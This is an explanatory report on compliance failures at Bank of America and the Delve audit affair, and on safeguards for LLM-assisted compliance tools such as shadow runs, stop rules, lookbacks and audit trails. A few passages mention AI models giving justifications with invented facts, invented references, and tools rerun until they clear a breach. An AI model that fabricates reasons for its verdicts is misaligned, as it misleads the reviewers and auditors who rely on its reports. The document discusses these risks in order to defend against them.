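On 13 October 2026, US regulators announced penalties against Bank of America that the US Treasury put at more than $1.21 billion in total. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, imposed $1.2 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, imposed $750 million, and this counts towards FinCEN's figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, reached a separate settlement of about $11.7 million.

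None of this is known to involve an LLM. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) describe systems that followed fixed rules written by the bank's own investigators, and say it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. The case helps show how errors spread, but it provides no evidence of how often language models make them.

The reused clearances belong to the smaller OFAC settlement. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a specialist's summary, gives the sequence. In May 2021 the bank automated the choice of intermediary banks for cross-border payments, using a directory from an outside vendor. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States imposed sanctions on several banks in that directory. The bank's software still chose some of them, and the bank's sanctions screening, which should have stopped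 the payments, let some through for three reasons:

- The bank had not yet updated its screening filter after a new sanction.
- Analysts mistook real alerts for false alarms and approved the payments.
- An "alert suppression rule" released a payment automatically when its alert exactly matched the criteria of one that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false alarm.

The third reason applied one analyst's decision to all later payments with the same details. If an analyst wrongly clears an alert on a payment through a blocked bank, later matching payments also go out without anyone seeing them. The analyst may never learn that the decision applied to more than one payment.

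The bank processed 403 payments worth $14.34 million through 35 blocked banks between February 2022 and March 2025. Nobody has published how many of these payments the suppression rule released, so the case shows that the rule let some payments through, but not that it was the main cause.

The same settlement covered several other faults. The table lists four of them with the blocked-bank payments, using the figures from Mr. Sanctions.

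| Fault | Payments | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sent payments to or through blocked banks. | 403, worth $14,340,100 | The bank knew of the problem in March 2022 but found its full extent only after an OFAC subpoena in January 2025. |
| The screening system ranked customers as low or medium priority even when name and date of birth both matched a blocked person. | 31, worth $56,258 | The bank identified the flaw six months before correcting it. |
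| A vendor's mistake left the sanctions list out of date for five weeks. | 6, worth $100,828 | The bank noticed about a month after another bank had stopped one of the payments. |
| One day's additions to the sanctions list failed to load. | 26, worth $146,543 | The bank re-examined its payments and reported itself to OFAC. |
| An analyst dismissed an alert about the owner of a business, and the account stayed open. | 6, worth $340 | The bank reviewed a later alert about the account some ten months after receiving it. |

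The two list failures had nearly the same effect. In 2023 the bank learned of the gap only after another institution caught a payment, but in 2025 it searched its own records and disclosed what it found. Under OFAC's guidelines, the base penalty for a self-disclosed violation in a case of this kind is half the value of the transaction, or about $73,000 in total for those 26 payments. Violations that the bank did not self-disclose follow a schedule of set amounts, which applied to 413 of the 475 violations. OFAC gave no reduction for cooperation or repairs.

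### The warnings behind the larger penalty

FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty concerned a different system, the one that monitors customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), Bank of America admits the facts and the violations. The violations included failing to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026).

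Part of the cause was a setting that applied to a whole class of customers. Crowley and Priamursky report that the bank set certain risk factors to zero for customers with exempt status, including factors for structuring (splitting cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit). Unlike a reviewer's mistake about one customer, a zero in the scoring table affects every exempt customer, and it produces no alert for a reviewer to check.

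Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) notes that the bank's internal validation reports repeatedly found badly set risk weights. When the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, the weights fell overall, and the bank presented the change as a way to reduce the caseload with a "permissible" loss of suspicious activity reports.

Some of the suspicious activity that the system captured also never reached an investigator. Crowley and Priamursky cite the OCC's finding that this share was between 18% and 44% from 2019 to 2023. *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), also from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the same percentages as the share of activity for which the bank filed no report, which is a different measure. In 2024, about 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned.

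The bank's validators could read the system's rules and found the bad weights, but the bank did not act on their findings for years. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) likewise reports that the bank knew for years that it was failing to escalate suspicious activity. A more transparent tool would not have helped with this failure to act. Crowley and Priamursky argue that if a system with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry even greater risks. That is plausible for faults nobody has found yet.

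### What case reports leave out

In most of these cases an outsider found the fault or forced a full investigation. Legal 500 recommends that banks treat a high share of externally triggered cases as a warning about their own monitoring, and a payment firm could track the same share. But the pattern is weak evidence about organisations in general, because the errors that become published cases tend to be the ones outsiders find. When a reviewer finds an invented clause before sign-off, the firm corrects the file and nobody publishes anything.

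Public cases also over-represent faults that are easy to prove. Anyone can show that a book does not exist, but proving that a tool overlooked a stricter rule for government contracts requires the payment file, the contract and the policy in force that day, all of which are confidential. Invented references therefore dominate the public record of LLM errors, although a false clear may do more harm. No published case appears to trace a loss to a false clear by an LLM-assisted compliance tool in as much detail as regulators have given for Bank of America's fixed rules. Such losses may be rare, or firms may not have recognised or disclosed them.

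A list of cases also can't show how often errors occur, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If courts had found 1,000 filings with invented authorities, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 among 10 million filings that used AI, but 1 in 50 among 50,000. A growing count may therefore reflect worse habits, more use of AI or more careful judges. Without an error rate, readers can't compare the tools with people, who also misquote cases and clear alerts by mistake.

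A case also cannot establish that a particular safeguard would have worked. An expiry date on clearances might have stopped some of Bank of America's payments, but the analyst who made the first mistake might have renewed the clearance. A case does establish that an error can spread by a certain route, and a firm can then look for that route in its own workflow.

### Eight ways to cut a route

The table lists the routes and a rule that the payment firm could adopt for each. The specific numbers are examples.

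| Measure | Route it cuts | Rule for the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | From an untested version to real payments | A new version judges every request for a month, but only the old version's verdicts count. |
| Staged release | From one faulty version to all cases at once | The new version then decides a random 5% of requests. |
| Hold | From a wrong verdict to an action nobody can undo | Selected payments wait until a reviewer has read the file. |
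| Expiry | From an old clearance to changed facts or rules | A decision about a recipient lapses after six months or when the policy changes. |
| Limit on reuse | From one case to others that look like it | The tool may not reuse an earlier decision for a payment above €10,000. |
| Stop rule with a named owner | From a known fault to continued use | Three false clears in a month's sample end automatic clearance until the head of compliance restores it. |
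| Rollback | From a faulty version to tomorrow's cases | The firm can return to the previous model and prompt within a day. |
| Lookback | From past errors to lasting harm | The firm re-examines the cases that the faulty version cleared. |

Engineers routinely use several of these measures when they release other software. For LLM-assisted compliance tools, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much any of the eight reduces errors or losses. The closest experiment is Ali's test of the evidence gate, which limited when one model could overturn another's choice but did not address old verdicts spreading to new cases. The available support for the measures consists of arithmetic and cases in which their absence did harm.

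### Trying a new version beside the old one

In a shadow run, the new version receives the same cases as the current process, but nobody acts on its verdicts. Suppose the payment firm's supplier offers an update. The current version misses 20 breaches a month. The new one misses 40, but the firm doesn't know that. A month's shadow run on 10,000 documents could give the following results.

| | Breaches | Compliant documents |
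|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 155 | 390 |
| Only the old version flags | 25 | 100 |
| Only the new version flags | 5 | 100 |
| Both versions clear | 15 | 9,210 |

Reviewers already read everything the old version flags, so the firm knows that 25 of the documents in the second row are breaches. The only extra reading is the 105 documents in the third row, which take about 26 hours. After that, the firm knows that the update would miss 25 breaches that the old version flags and find 5 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 trials.

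A simple comparison of totals would have hidden this, because the new version flags only 20 fewer documents than the old one.

The shadow run does not find the 15 breaches that both versions clear, so it compares the versions without measuring how many breaches either one misses. It also cannot show how reviewers will respond to the new version's justifications, since nobody relies on them yet. Both versions have to run for the whole month. A firm replacing a manual process with its first tool can compare the tool's verdicts with its staff's in the same way, but the staff still have to read every document, and their mistakes will look like the tool's.

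The next step is a staged release, in which the new version's decisions take effect for a small share of cases, and the firm increases the share if nothing goes wrong. At 5%, the payment firm's faulty update would let through about one extra breach a month instead of 20.

The small share also makes a subtle fault much harder to see. Those 500 documents contain about 10 breaches, of which the old version would miss one and the new version two. No sample or flag count could distinguish the versions in a reasonable time. Staged release mostly protects against large faults, such as a connection failure that makes the new version clear everything. The firm would normally expect one or two flags a day from that 5%, so it would notice within a week if they stopped.

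The firm should choose the 5% at random. Starting with small payments would limit the money at risk, but it wouldn't test the two-signature rule, which applies only above €10,000. A version that misreads the rule could handle small payments perfectly for months and then fail as soon as the firm extended it to larger ones.

### Holds, expiry dates and limits on reuse

A hold delays an action so that someone can still prevent it. Under the sampling plan described earlier, reviewers read 800 cleared requests a month and can expect to find five or six false clears. If they read the requests after payment, the firm has to recover the money from five or six recipients. Holding the 800 payments until a reviewer has read the requests lets the firm stop the wrongly cleared ones before any money leaves. The reading takes 200 hours either way, but the hold delays about 9% of the cleared payments.

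A hold helps only if the firm runs checks while it lasts. During a two-day delay on all payments, for example, the firm could fetch late contract records and run the affected requests again.

Bank of America's settlement includes one error that staff stopped in time. According to Mr. Sanctions, in April 2025 staff wrongly let a business owner move $189,869 from restricted accounts into a new, unrestricted one. Sanctions staff noticed and blocked the new accounts before the owner could use the money. Mr. Sanctions describes nothing that suggests a planned hold, but as with a planned hold, staff had time to act before the wrong decision became irreversible. Court filings and signed reports have a similar gap between the last draft and delivery, which is the time to look up the references.

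Expiry dates deal with clearances that stay in force after the facts behind them have changed. The payment firm's tool has to determine whether a recipient counts as a sales agent, and it would be natural to do this once and store the answer. Suppose it wrongly classifies an agent who receives two large payments a month as an ordinary consultant. None of those payments will need a second signature. If an informant exposes the mistake after two years, that one error will have led to 48 improper payments.

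With a six-month expiry, the firm reassesses the agent after 12 payments. If each reassessment has an even chance of finding the mistake, the expected number of improper payments over the two years is:

12 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 22.5

This is less than half of 48, but the benefit depends on the reassessment having an even chance of catching the mistake. If the same model reads the same file again, it will probably repeat the mistake and renew the clearance. The reassessment is more likely to catch it if a person does the work or if it draws on a different source of information, such as the agent's contract. Manually reassessing 600 recipients twice a year, at 15 minutes each time, would take 300 hours a year, or 25 a month.

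Some clearances should also lapse when the basis for them changes, whatever their age. When the firm lowered its threshold in January, every decision that depended on the old one immediately became doubtful. For a bank, the obvious trigger is a change to the sanctions list. An alert about a bank added to the list yesterday should not match a clearance from last year, however similar the payment details are.

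Limits on reuse determine which later cases may use an earlier verdict. Reuse does not necessarily raise the average error rate. If the tool wrongly classifies one recipient in a hundred, about 1% of payments carry the wrong classification whether it stores the answer or works it out each time. But reuse changes how the errors are distributed. When the tool classifies a recipient afresh for each payment, an unstable error shows up as a contradiction, such as the same recipient being an agent in March and a consultant in April, and a program can search for such conflicts. Reusing a stored answer removes these conflicts, so the search would miss the error.

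For this reason the payment firm should forbid reuse of an earlier assessment where a mistake would be most costly. A recipient's status decides whether a payment above €10,000 needs a second signature, so the firm could require a fresh assessment for those payments and allow reuse for smaller ones. Crowley and Priamursky recommend that legal, compliance and technical staff decide together which alerts need closer review and which the system may clear automatically.

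The firm also needs a record of each time the tool reuses a past verdict. An LLM-assisted tool can do this less visibly than a fixed rule does, for instance when its search retrieves past justifications and the model treats them as precedents. If each verdict lists the earlier cases in its prompt, a firm that reverses a bad clearance can immediately find the payments that relied on it. The simplest precaution is to keep past verdicts out of the store of rules.

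### Stopping the tool and going back

A stop rule sets out in advance which finding ends automatic clearance and who must act on it. Bank of America learned in March 2022 that blocked banks were in its routing directory. After several attempts, it made a lasting fix in January 2023. According to Legal 500, the bank also lacked an objective tolerance for missed cases in its money laundering monitoring for most of the period. Without such a number, managers can treat each new finding as just another matter to investigate.

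The payment firm's rule, three false clears in a random sample of 300 clearances, would behave as follows.

| False clears a month | Chance that the rule stops the tool that month |
|---|---|
| 20 (normal) | 3% |
| 40 (after a bad update) | 14% |
| 120 (after the old threshold returns) | 73% |

The rule would stop the tool needlessly about once every three years. It works fairly well against a large failure but poorly against a doubling, which has only a 36% chance of triggering it within three months. Lowering the limit to two false clears would raise the monthly chance of catching the doubling to 37%, but the firm would then stop a normal tool in about one month out of seven. Adding a second trigger based on the fixed test cases would be better, since the firm can rerun those every week.

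The owner of the rule has to be a named person who can halt the tool without asking the sales department. Stopping is expensive, which gives the owner a strong reason to hesitate. When Bank of America finally lowered its monitoring thresholds, it projected twice as many investigations and a need for roughly 750 more staff, according to Legal 500. At the payment firm, reading all 10,000 documents by hand would take 18 people. An owner whose only alternative is manual review will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

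Rollback makes it more practical to stop a faulty tool, because the firm can return to the previous version instead of to paper processes. The old model must still be available, but many firms rent their models from suppliers who retire old versions on their own schedule. A firm can negotiate for advance notice and a period when both versions are available. It should also test the rollback before it needs one.

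The firm should store separate versions of the model, the prompt and the policy text. If it restores last year's complete system to get the old model back, it also restores the €15,000 threshold, which is a different fault. In the shadow run above, the previous version also missed five breaches a month that the new version caught. Rollback affects only future cases, and the payments that the faulty version cleared have already gone out.

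### A lookback after a bad update

A lookback is a review of past cases after a fault in the process is found. Suppose the payment firm skipped the shadow run and installed the update everywhere. False clears rose from 20 to 40 a month, and the firm discovered this after three months and rolled back the update. In that time, the tool judged 30,000 documents. The firm can use the stored record for each case to select those that need another look.

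| Stored field | Cases to select | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The updated version | The fault came with the update. |
| Time of the verdict | From installation to rollback | This catches records with a missing or wrong version number. |
| Verdict | "Compliant" | Reviewers have already read the flagged cases. |
| Payment status | All, with unpaid requests first | The firm can still stop these payments. |
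| Earlier verdicts used | Any later case that relied on a selected one | The error may have spread beyond the three months. |

The faulty version flagged 650 documents a month and cleared 9,350, so the first three fields select 28,050 cases over three months. Of these, 120 are false clears. Three months would normally produce 60, and the update added a net 60.

Reading all 28,050 cleared cases at 15 minutes each would take one person about 7,000 hours, or 50 months of work. The firm can start with a much smaller group by running the previous version on all of them and reading only those it flags. If the two versions differ as they did in the shadow run, the previous version will flag 125 of each month's cleared cases, or 375 in total. Reviewers can read these in about 94 hours and will find 75 breaches.

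Another 45 breaches remain because both versions clear them. They are spread over 27,675 cases, or about one in 615. The firm can look for some of them among the requests with warning signs, but the update did not cause these misses, and the firm has to rely on ordinary sampling to catch them, as in any other month.

Rerunning the cases on the previous version works because the fault was in the model. If the contract system had failed to deliver its records, the previous version would read the same incomplete files and clear the same payments again. The firm would then have to find the affected cases by checking their inputs, for example by comparing the recipients of all cleared payments with the current list of government contracts.

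Without the model version in the record, the firm might not know when an unannounced update arrived, and would have to go back to the last date on which it knew the tool worked. If its last successful test run was two months before the update, the lookback would cover five months and 46,710 cleared cases. Weekly test runs would reduce the uncertainty about the update's date to a few days.

Bank of America ran only one lookback for the payments through blocked banks, and Mr. Sanctions describes it as narrow. The bank had already told OFAC more than once that it was investigating, but it did not find the full extent of the problem until the subpoena. In another lookback, in September 2023, it rescreened all its customer records while moving to a new platform, which produced more alerts than its staff could handle. They did not get to the alert about the business whose owner was under sanctions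 until about July 2024. A firm therefore needs to estimate in advance how many cases a search will return and assign people to read them.

Regulators may also require an outside party to review past transactions. Mondo Visione's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Issues Cease And Desist* reproduces the announcement of a December 2024 order that made the bank hire an independent consultant for lookback reviews. FinCEN's order of October 2026 also requires a review of past transactions with a third party, as Mundo Now reports. An outside reviewer has less reason to define the search narrowly than the people who missed the problem, but can only select cases by the fields the firm stored at the time.

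## Audit and independent assurance

A reviewer at the payment firm decides whether individual requests may go ahead, while an auditor tests whether the whole process works, including the reviewers' part in it, and reports to the board instead of the compliance department. If the auditor only reviewed another thousand requests, the board wouldn't know whether some payments bypass the tool or whether anyone fixes the faults found.

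### An audit of the payment firm

Suppose the audit covers six months, in which the tool judged 60,000 requests and cleared 55,980. To set the scope, the auditor first writes down the claim to test, which is that the tool judged every request, under the policy in force at the time, before the firm paid. The auditor must take the list of payments from the bank statements, because the tool's log contains only the requests that reached the tool. If 300 payments have no matching verdict, perhaps because staff released urgent ones by hand, no test of the tool's accuracy would have found them. The auditor also compares the firm's policies with the rule store, since the tool cannot apply a policy that nobody uploaded.

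The auditor then reruns 200 stored cases with the original files, rule text, prompt, settings and model version. A few verdicts will probably differ. In the safety-policy test by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts differed in 6.3% of identical reruns, and at that rate about 13 of the 200 would change. If 40 change, the stored record probably lacks something the tool used, such as a contract it fetched during the original run. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the auditor should report that this test is impossible instead of quietly running the new one. Matching verdicts show only that the record is good enough to reproduce them, not that they are correct.

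To check the tool's verdicts, the auditor draws a sample of cases and two experts judge each one again separately, without seeing the tool's verdict, its justification or the reviewer's decision. The experts collect the evidence again from the contract and payment systems, because the audit would otherwise miss any record that never reached the tool. An auditor who uses an LLM for this work should avoid the tool's model family, because a related model could make the same mistakes.

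The two experts need 200 hours in total to review a random sample of 400 clearances. At the firm's usual error rate, the sample contains fewer than one false clear on average. By the sampling arithmetic above, it can therefore reveal a sharp rise in misses but is too small to confirm the normal miss rate.

The auditor can learn more about the reviewers from work they have already done. Under the firm's sampling plan, they read 800 cleared requests a month, or 4,800 in the period, which should include about 33 false clears. If the reviewers overturned 25 clears, they are evidently reading the files. If they overturned none, it is much more likely that they approve whatever they see than that the tool had an exceptionally good half-year. Seeded errors would help the auditor tell which explanation is right. The override rate on flagged requests would not, because 73% of flags are false alarms,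 so a reviewer who rejected nearly every flag unread could look diligent.

A reviewer's decision also has to reach the payments team. To test this, the auditor takes 50 requests that reviewers refused and checks the bank statements to see whether any were paid.

The auditor also follows up on faults the firm already knows about, gathered from samples, complaints and the previous audit, and checks that each has an identified cause, a repair, a test on new cases and, where necessary, a lookback. A closed ticket doesn't prove that the repair worked. If the log records that someone deleted the old €15,000 policy in March, the auditor can submit a test request for €12,000 with one signature and see whether the tool flags it. Bank of America's validators reported badly set risk weights for years before the bank acted, so the list of open faults should go to the board with the date when each one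 first appeared.

### What the audit trail must hold

The auditor can do little of this without an audit trail, which records the inputs, rule text, model version, output, reviewer and decision for each case. The payment firm's audit trail would need the following entries.

| What the firm stores | What the auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The request and all attached records, as the tool received them | Whether the tool had the facts it needed |
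| Each system the tool queried, and whether it responded | Whether a missing contract means that none exists or that the contract system was down |
| The rule text and its version, with the passages the search returned | Whether the tool applied the policy in force |
| The model version, prompt and settings | Whether a rerun is a fair repeat, and which cases a faulty update affected |
| Every run, including those whose verdict nobody used | Whether someone resubmitted a request until the tool cleared it |
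| The verdict, the justification and any earlier cases in the prompt | Where an error may have spread |
| The reviewer's name, first verdict, files opened, final decision and times | Whether the review could have caught the fault |
| The payment, hold or refusal that followed | Whether the decision took effect |
| Later corrections, stored beside the original entry | Whether anyone rewrote the record after a fault came to light |

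A firm could store all of this and still have an audit trail full of false reasons. An exact copy of a model's justification proves only that the model generated that text. Shergadwala's judges gave consistent verdicts with invented word counts, which a complete log would have preserved. Tamper-proof storage protects an entry against later changes, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. Notes that a reviewer pasted from the justification have the same weakness.

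The auditor therefore has to compare the stated reasons with something outside the trail. For example, the approval system will show whether a second manager approved a payment. The auditor can also change the fact that supposedly decided the case and run it again. Suppose the tool's stated reason for clearing a payment was an exemption. With the exemption removed from the file, the verdict should change to "non-compliant". If the tool still clears the payment, the verdict probably did not depend on the exemption, unless the payment was also compliant for another reason.

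### The Delve affair

An audit loses its value if the people under audit, or their supplier, write its conclusions. In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a US start-up whose software helps companies prepare for compliance audits, of writing the conclusions of its customers' audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company's valuation peaked at $300 million.

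Much of Delve's business concerns SOC 2 reports. To produce one, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The company then shows the report to customers who are about to trust it with data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards and requires the accounting firm to be independent of the company it examines.

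The accusations against Delve appeared on 18 March, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. Their pseudonymous author, DeepDelver, claims in *Delve* (2026) to work for a client of the company and to have compared notes with other clients. The central allegation is that Delve generated the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then approved them. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) repeats a claim, attributed to leaked drafts, that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports had identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes, apart from the name, logo and signature.

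In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies that it issues reports or fabricates evidence, and says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. The table separates the allegations and Delve's answers from what Delve's own statements confirm.

| Allegation | Delve's answer | What Delve's statements confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are nearly identical. | Clients adopt a fixed set of controls, so overlap is normal. | Delve uses templates that auditors provide. |
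| Delve writes the conclusions before any audit. | Only the auditors issue final reports and opinions. | Customers can edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. |
| The audit firms approve reports without real checks. | They are established firms that other platforms also use. | Delve later began removing firms that did not meet its standards. |
| Delve supplies evidence of board meetings that never took place. | The minutes are templates for customers to correct. | Delve provides templates for board minutes. |
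| Delve left confidential audit data open to the public. | An attacker bought access under false pretences and took the data. | An internal spreadsheet that tracked audits got out. |

None of these confirmations establishes fraud. A draft written before the tests could be harmless, because a SOC 2 report includes the company's own description of its systems. It would be improper for the draft to already contain the auditor's findings, and whether it did remains in dispute.

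Delve changed its practices within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik admitted that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", but he also called the accusations a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and stolen data. He offered customers free repeat audits, promised them direct contact with their auditors and stopped all automation that interacts with audit workflows. The Tech reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. These steps show that the company and its backer took the matter seriously, but a firm might offer repeat audits just to calm its customers. No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on whether the reports were false.

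The 99.8% figure would need careful interpretation even if someone confirmed it, because two honest audits of the same standard controls will share a lot of wording. They should differ in what the auditor examined and found. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises suspicion when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. Even if each honest audit had only a 2% chance of finding a problem, 200 independent audits would all come out clean less than 2% of the time. DeepDelver alleges that Delve told clients its auditors had never flagged an issue with its process.

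The affair provides hardly any evidence about errors by language models. DeepDelver complains that the product contained almost no AI, and Kaushik replies that it automated 70% of a security questionnaire. The affair is relevant here because the vendor of an LLM-assisted compliance tool could also collect the evidence, draft the report and bring the auditor its customers.

A company's controls may be sound even if its audit is doubtful. Scape, a Delve customer, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. But Scape's clients had wanted a report so that they wouldn't have to take its word for that.

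### Who checks the auditors

In February, before the accusations appeared, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that auditors' independence comes into question if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that refers clients to them promises favourable outcomes. In April, the AICPA published guidance for accountants who have a business arrangement with a tool provider and also audit that provider's customers. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) says the threats to compliance with its ethics code could be significant. Plante Moran, an audit firm with an interest in the subject, says in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) that the auditor, not a commercial relationship, must determine the scope, timing, evidence and conclusions.

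The payment firm's board should choose and pay the auditor, and the tool's vendor should have no say in either. The vendor can provide logs and answer questions, but it should not select the sample or draft the findings.

Accounting firms in the United States also undergo peer review, in which an accountant from an unconnected firm examines their work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports that the AICPA now tells reviewers of SOC 2 work that one file is often not enough, since a copied report can look normal by itself. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt its work to each client, the engagements do not conform to professional standards.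 The article does not name Delve.

Comparing five reports is enough to expose a firm that copies nearly everything. If only a fifth of its reports are copies of one another, a random sample of five will include two or more copies 26% of the time. The payment firm's auditor has an easier job, because a program can compare all the justifications and reviewers' notes and list those that give the same reasons for very different payments.

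Peer review does find problems at accounting firms that perform audits or similar work. New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) gives draft figures from the body that administers most of the state's reviews. In 2025, 23 of 188 firms failed and another 14 passed with deficiencies, about 20% in total. In 2022 the share was 37% of 228 firms. Firms have a review every three years, so many of the same firms are probably in both groups, and some of the improvement may have come from weak firms leaving. The figures cover all such work, not SOC 2 alone, and a failed review doesn't mean that every report by that firm is wrong.

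The oversight committee also found that entries in the AICPA's database were late and sometimes inaccurate. The AICPA could not give it a complete list of firms, so the committee cannot easily tell whether a firm that should be under review has been left out. The same completeness problem arose at the start of the payment firm's audit.

### What authorities require or advise

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logs and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that those people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop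 the system.

Keeping records for six months would not be long enough for the payment firm. If an informant exposed a misclassified sales agent after two years, the records of most of the improper payments could be gone.

The tool's risk class depends on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and decisions on public benefits. Checking payments to sales agents is not among them, and the entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But the annex includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour. If the payment firm began ranking its managers by how often their requests broke the policy, the same software could become high-risk.

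These duties do not apply yet. The EU originally planned to apply most of them from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7) that separated the testing of a model from the audit of that testing. They expected "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with enough influence to get changes made. Validation included comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and it applied to vendor models too. Internal audit then had to assess whether the whole arrangement worked, without repeating the validation. The guidance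 predates LLMs, and a bank should follow whichever version its supervisor now applies. Comparing outputs with outcomes is harder for a compliance tool than for a credit model, because a bad loan eventually shows up in the accounts but a case the tool wrongly cleared may never be discovered.

The September 2024 edition of the US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions that prosecutors ask when they assess a company's compliance programme. They ask which controls keep AI reliable and within its intended use, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess it. They also ask how the company measures the accuracy, precision or recall of its data analytics models. The payment firm's ordinary routine did not give it the information to answer the question about recall. The questions guide prosecutors and create no separate legal duty,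 but a company under investigation would want answers ready.

Audit regulators have written mostly about auditors' own use of AI. Staff of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reported in July 2024 that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, and that people remained responsible for the results. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on how auditors should document AI tools. Its accompanying review found that the six largest audit firms generally did not measure how automated tools affected audit quality. An auditor who criticises the payment firm for not knowing its tool's miss rate may therefore not know the miss rate of its own audit software.

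Journal of Accountancy reports that the PCAOB's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases than in 2024 in which an auditor lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion on financial statements. The reported results don't separate audits that used AI from those that didn't, and no regulator appears to have published inspection findings on LLM-assisted compliance tools.

### Whether using a tool could count as evidence of compliance

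In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) forecast cheaper compliance because AI agents could follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, run safety tests and file reports. Some costs would remain, such as those of physical security and of tests that need human participants, and they expect these to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does.

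One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. A sample clause would bring a law on exporting dangerous AI models into force only after an official finds an automated system that can tell which models the law covers. Using placeholder figures, the clause requires that the system cost no more than $10,000 per check, wrongly include at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

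The other proposal concerns firms that already use such software. Regulators would approve certain tools, and a firm that used one properly might face fewer inspections or receive a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning the regulator could still prove a breach. In a stronger version, proper use would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would block negligence claims. The EU AI Act offers a partial precedent, since it lets some developers rely on approved codes of practice to demonstrate compliance.

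There is a good argument for giving firms some credit for using imperfect tools. Suppose the payment firm had no tool and its reviewers read 1,000 random requests a month. Those requests would contain about 20 breaches, and reviewers who missed 20% of them would catch 16. With the tool, the same reviewers read 670 flagged requests containing 180 breaches, and at the same miss rate they catch 144. A regulator who penalised the firm for relying on an imperfect tool would push it back to random review, which looks more careful but catches far fewer breaches.

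At the far stricter 1% limits, the payment firm's tool would miss 2 breaches a month instead of 20 and raise 98 false alarms instead of 490. No published test appears to show an LLM-assisted compliance tool meeting both limits on real cases. In the regenold challenge, the best purpose-built assistant failed at least one criterion on about a tenth of the questions, though the assistants did not have to give verdicts.

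Proving that a tool meets the limit on misses would also be hard. By the earlier calculation, the tool would have to catch about 300 known breaches without missing one. In O'Keefe and Frazier's example, the test cases would be AI models that help amateurs to engineer a pathogen, and an official is unlikely to have 300 of those.

The presumption has a different weakness, because a regulator rarely investigates payments at random. Suppose it has grounds to suspect 1,000 payments, of which 500 are breaches. At its usual error rates, the tool would have cleared 50 of the breaches and 475 of the compliant payments. A clearance would then lower the chance of a breach from 50% to about 10%, which is strong evidence in the firm's favour. But if the suspicions concern government contracts that never reached the tool, it may have cleared all 500 breaches. The chance of a breach among the cleared payments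 would then be about 51%, so a clearance would be no evidence of compliance. A presumption based on the tool's average accuracy would therefore protect the firm most where the tool misses the most breaches.

O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to firms that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it, and they want tools that resist manipulation. But someone still has to discover that the information was incomplete, and fewer inspections would make that discovery less likely. Bank of America, for example, found the full extent of its payments through blocked banks only after a subpoena.

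A firm might also rerun an approved tool until it gets the verdict it wants. If the tool clears a particular breach in one run out of ten, submitting it ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one clearance, which the firm could then file as its evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier point out a related danger in their pathogen example, where someone could use the automated evaluator's scores to train a more dangerous model.

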